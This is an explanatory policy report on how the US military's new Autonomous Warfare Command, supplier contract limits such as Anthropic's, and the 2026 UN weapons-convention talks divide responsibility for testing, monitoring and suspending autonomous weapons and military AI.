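*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September. It is to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the Army or Navy, and he wants it to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". The services now buy weapons and train crews, while other commands direct most operations. The new command would do some of both. Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

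This could get faults fixed sooner. An operator who finds that a drone mistakes harvesters for tanks could tell the organisation that pays the engineers. But the same organisation would want the drone in battle and would help decide whether it was ready. If frontline units can also order their own changes, somebody has to track dozens of versions and stop units from installing untested ones.

It isn't yet clear who will be responsible for suspending a faulty model. Directive 3000.09 gives monitoring duties to the service or agency that owns a weapon. According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), Hegseth also created a manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems in July, who reports directly to top leadership. For the next year, a service, this manager and the team setting up the command may all have a say over the same drone. Unless someone assigns the duty to suspend a faulty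 model, each may leave it to the others.

A Pentagon memo of 30 November set the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The department is to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Vincent reports no deadline for deciding who takes over monitoring or suspension.

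The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate "available authorities" if Congress doesn't act. Delegated powers are quicker to create and easier to revoke than statutory ones. They also don't need a vote, so Congress would lose its best chance to attach safety duties to them.

### Limits set by suppliers

A company that sells AI to the military can write its own limits into the contract. According to Liang, Hegseth ordered a policy on 9 January 2026 requiring suppliers to allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

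The Pentagon holds that the law sets the limits and that soldiers are responsible for obeying them. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use on the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". One argument for this position is democratic, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Another is that a unit in combat can't stop to check whether a supplier approves of its mission.

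The argument for letting suppliers limit how their models are used is that the law permits a lot. No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so a use that breaks the directive may still be lawful. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore relies on rules that the customer can rewrite. The supplier may also know better than the customer where a model fails.

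A contract could partly satisfy both sides by tying its limits to the department's own policy. If it refers to the policy as it stood on a certain date, later changes to the policy don't affect the contract, but if it refers to the policy "as amended", the supplier's limits loosen as soon as the department loosens its policy.

A ban on fully autonomous weapons also leaves many uses of AI unrestricted. The US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or roughly one every 90 seconds, according to a Washington Post report cited by IANS. If people reviewed and approved each target, this use would not have made the weapons fully autonomous, however brief the reviews. A supplier worried about careless approval would need a different restriction, such as a minimum review time.

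Since June, NSPM-11 has pushed in the other direction, with its order that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. A supplier that discovers a breach then has few ways to respond. What it can discover in the first place depends on where its model runs:

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can see | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own servers | Requests and answers, if the contract lets it look | Refuse requests or end the service, unless the contract forbids this |
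| A classified government network | Very little, unless its own cleared staff work there | Ask for an audit; decline to supply the next version |
| The weapon itself | Nothing, until someone shares the records | Go to court or decline to renew the contract |

Even full access to the requests might not be enough for a supplier to tell how the military uses its model. If the military asks the model which vehicles in an image are tanks, the request looks the same whether an officer reads the answer or other software passes it straight to a missile. The supplier would have to inspect the whole system to tell the difference. It could train the model to refuse such requests, but the model would then be useless for the analysis the contract allows.

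A supplier's limit on autonomous weapons therefore depends mostly on the customer's promise to follow it. The limit would be easier to enforce if the contract let an inspector with a security clearance, independent of both parties, examine how the military has connected the model to its weapons.

### The UN talks

States negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

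The convention's expert group had provisionally agreed on a detailed draft by December 2025. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for states to limit a weapon's types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and to keep the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement. States should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or equip it to destroy or disable itself. They should also test it realistically, train the people in charge, act against automation bias and review later modifications that significantly affect its targeting. The text used "should" for most of these measures, but "must" for the duty to have mechanisms for investigating possible violations of the law of war.

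The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, according to the Post's account in IANS. They removed a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and another that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch, also cited by IANS, reported that references to explainability, traceability, design and development had also been removed.

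The loss of "design and development" matters for lifecycle safeguards because an operator can't abort an attack if designers left out the link needed to do so. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the report still contained a broad range of measures to reduce risk at various stages, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

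The report's description of an autonomous weapon is broader than the American one. It covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by the operator. The chair confirmed that only a system's capabilities matter, not its purpose. Anduril's Altius drones would therefore probably fall under the UN description, even though an operator's approval of each attack keeps them semi-autonomous under the US directive.

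EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that in a network, any of several sensors may supply the data that identifies a target, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. If being able to contribute is enough to bring a component into a legal review, a state might have to include a sensor or a piece of analysis software, though neither is a weapon. That would close a gap in reviews that cover only the munition, but reviewers could hardly examine every possible combination.

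Some states joined the consensus on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. Turkey's delegate said this, according to another United Nations transcript, and added that even the word "must" in the agreed text only reflects duties a state already has. Turkey also rejected any reading that would require constant direct human control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

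### The November 2026 review conference

Most governments at the convention's review conference in Geneva wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

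Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the mandate was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning of 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

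The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The group has moved from listing elements to drafting, but any state that dislikes the draft can still block it.

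| Commitment | Is it binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| General law of war, such as the ban on attacking civilians | Yes, on every party to a conflict | Investigators and courts, usually after the harm |
| Article 36 review of new weapons | Yes, for members of Additional Protocol I; disputed for others | Each state checks itself |
| The expert group's report of September 2026 | No | Nobody |
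| The mandate of November 2026 | It commits the group to drafting, but doesn't require states to change any weapon | The states, when they receive the draft |
| Declarations on responsible military AI | No | Each state checks itself |

The declarations in the last row come from outside the convention. Governments have held summits on responsible military AI since 2023, when the United States launched a political declaration at the first one in The Hague. States that endorse it say they will test military AI throughout its lifecycle, train the people who use it and keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration has no inspectors and no penalty for a state that stops following it.

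Voluntary commitments can still help people inside a government. An official who wants money for a test range can point to a promise the minister has made in public. But a new minister can withdraw the promise, and allies may not learn of the change until a weapon fails.
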